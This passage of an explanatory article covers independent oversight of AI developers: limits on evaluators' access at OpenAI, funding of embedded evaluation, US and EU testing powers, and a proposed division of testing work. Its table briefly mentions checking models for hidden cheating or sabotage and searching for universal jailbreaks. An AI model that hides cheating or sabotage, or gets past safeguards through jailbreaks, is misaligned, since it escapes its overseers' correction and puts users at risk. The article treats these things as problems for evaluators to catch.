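These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised evaluators in September. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that nobody can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on an approved list,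 and it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The list of approved contacts is a nuisance, but Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more serious, because the public has no other way to learn about those models. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than nothing but doesn't inform anyone outside.

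Giving a company time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings is easier to justify. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI wanted this. Security researchers already give software companies such time, but evaluators would need a firm deadline to stop a company from delaying publication indefinitely.

Who should pay is also an open question. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. A firm with that much at stake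 may be reluctant to upset the company it evaluates.

### What governments can require

The companies could withdraw most of this access. Those that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but that pledge depends on their willingness to keep it.

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 that month and, as the Center for AI Safety reported, restricted the release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result amounts to licensing. By early November the administration was refusing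 to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Officials may be testing models thoroughly under it, but outsiders can't tell, and the government's access doesn't extend to independent researchers.

The EU has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act applies mainly to models on the European market, so the Commission's power to test is largely limited to released models, though it can get better access than customers have. For testing before release, the EU relies more on its code of practice, which treats 20 business days as appropriate, but companies don't always allow that long.

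### Dividing the work

Public testers and testers with special access can't do each other's jobs, so it makes more sense to treat their work as complementary. Transluce writes that embedded assessments like its own "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight". The table gives a rough division of labour.

| Task | Better placed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring dangerous abilities | Invited testers | They can test without safeguards |
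| Checking for hidden cheating or sabotage | Invited testers | They can read the raw reasoning |
| Watching training and internal use | Embedded evaluators | Customers never see either |
| Finding unexpected faults in ordinary use | The public | Far more people try far more things |
| Comparing companies' safeguards | Unaffiliated testers | They can use the same method everywhere and publish a ranking |
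| Checking fixes and later versions | Unaffiliated testers | They test what customers actually get |
| Finding universal jailbreaks | Both | Inside feedback speeds up the search, and public tests show what an attacker could do |

The two kinds of testing would work better together if the testers shared more information. Once OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses UK AISI found in GPT-5.6 Sol, UK AISI could give FAR.AI a list of the types of attack that had worked, without the prompts. FAR.AI could then check through an ordinary account whether the fixes held and whether the same types of attack worked on Grok or Gemini. Invited testers could also use complaints about released models to choose what to look for in the next one.

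One weakness of treating public testing and pre-release access as complements is that a developer can point to one as a reason to neglect the other. Only public testing can continue without the developer's invitation, but it covers less if companies keep their strongest models for internal use. Embedded evaluators and governments would then have to do all the outside checking of those models, under terms that still let the companies control much of what the public learns.
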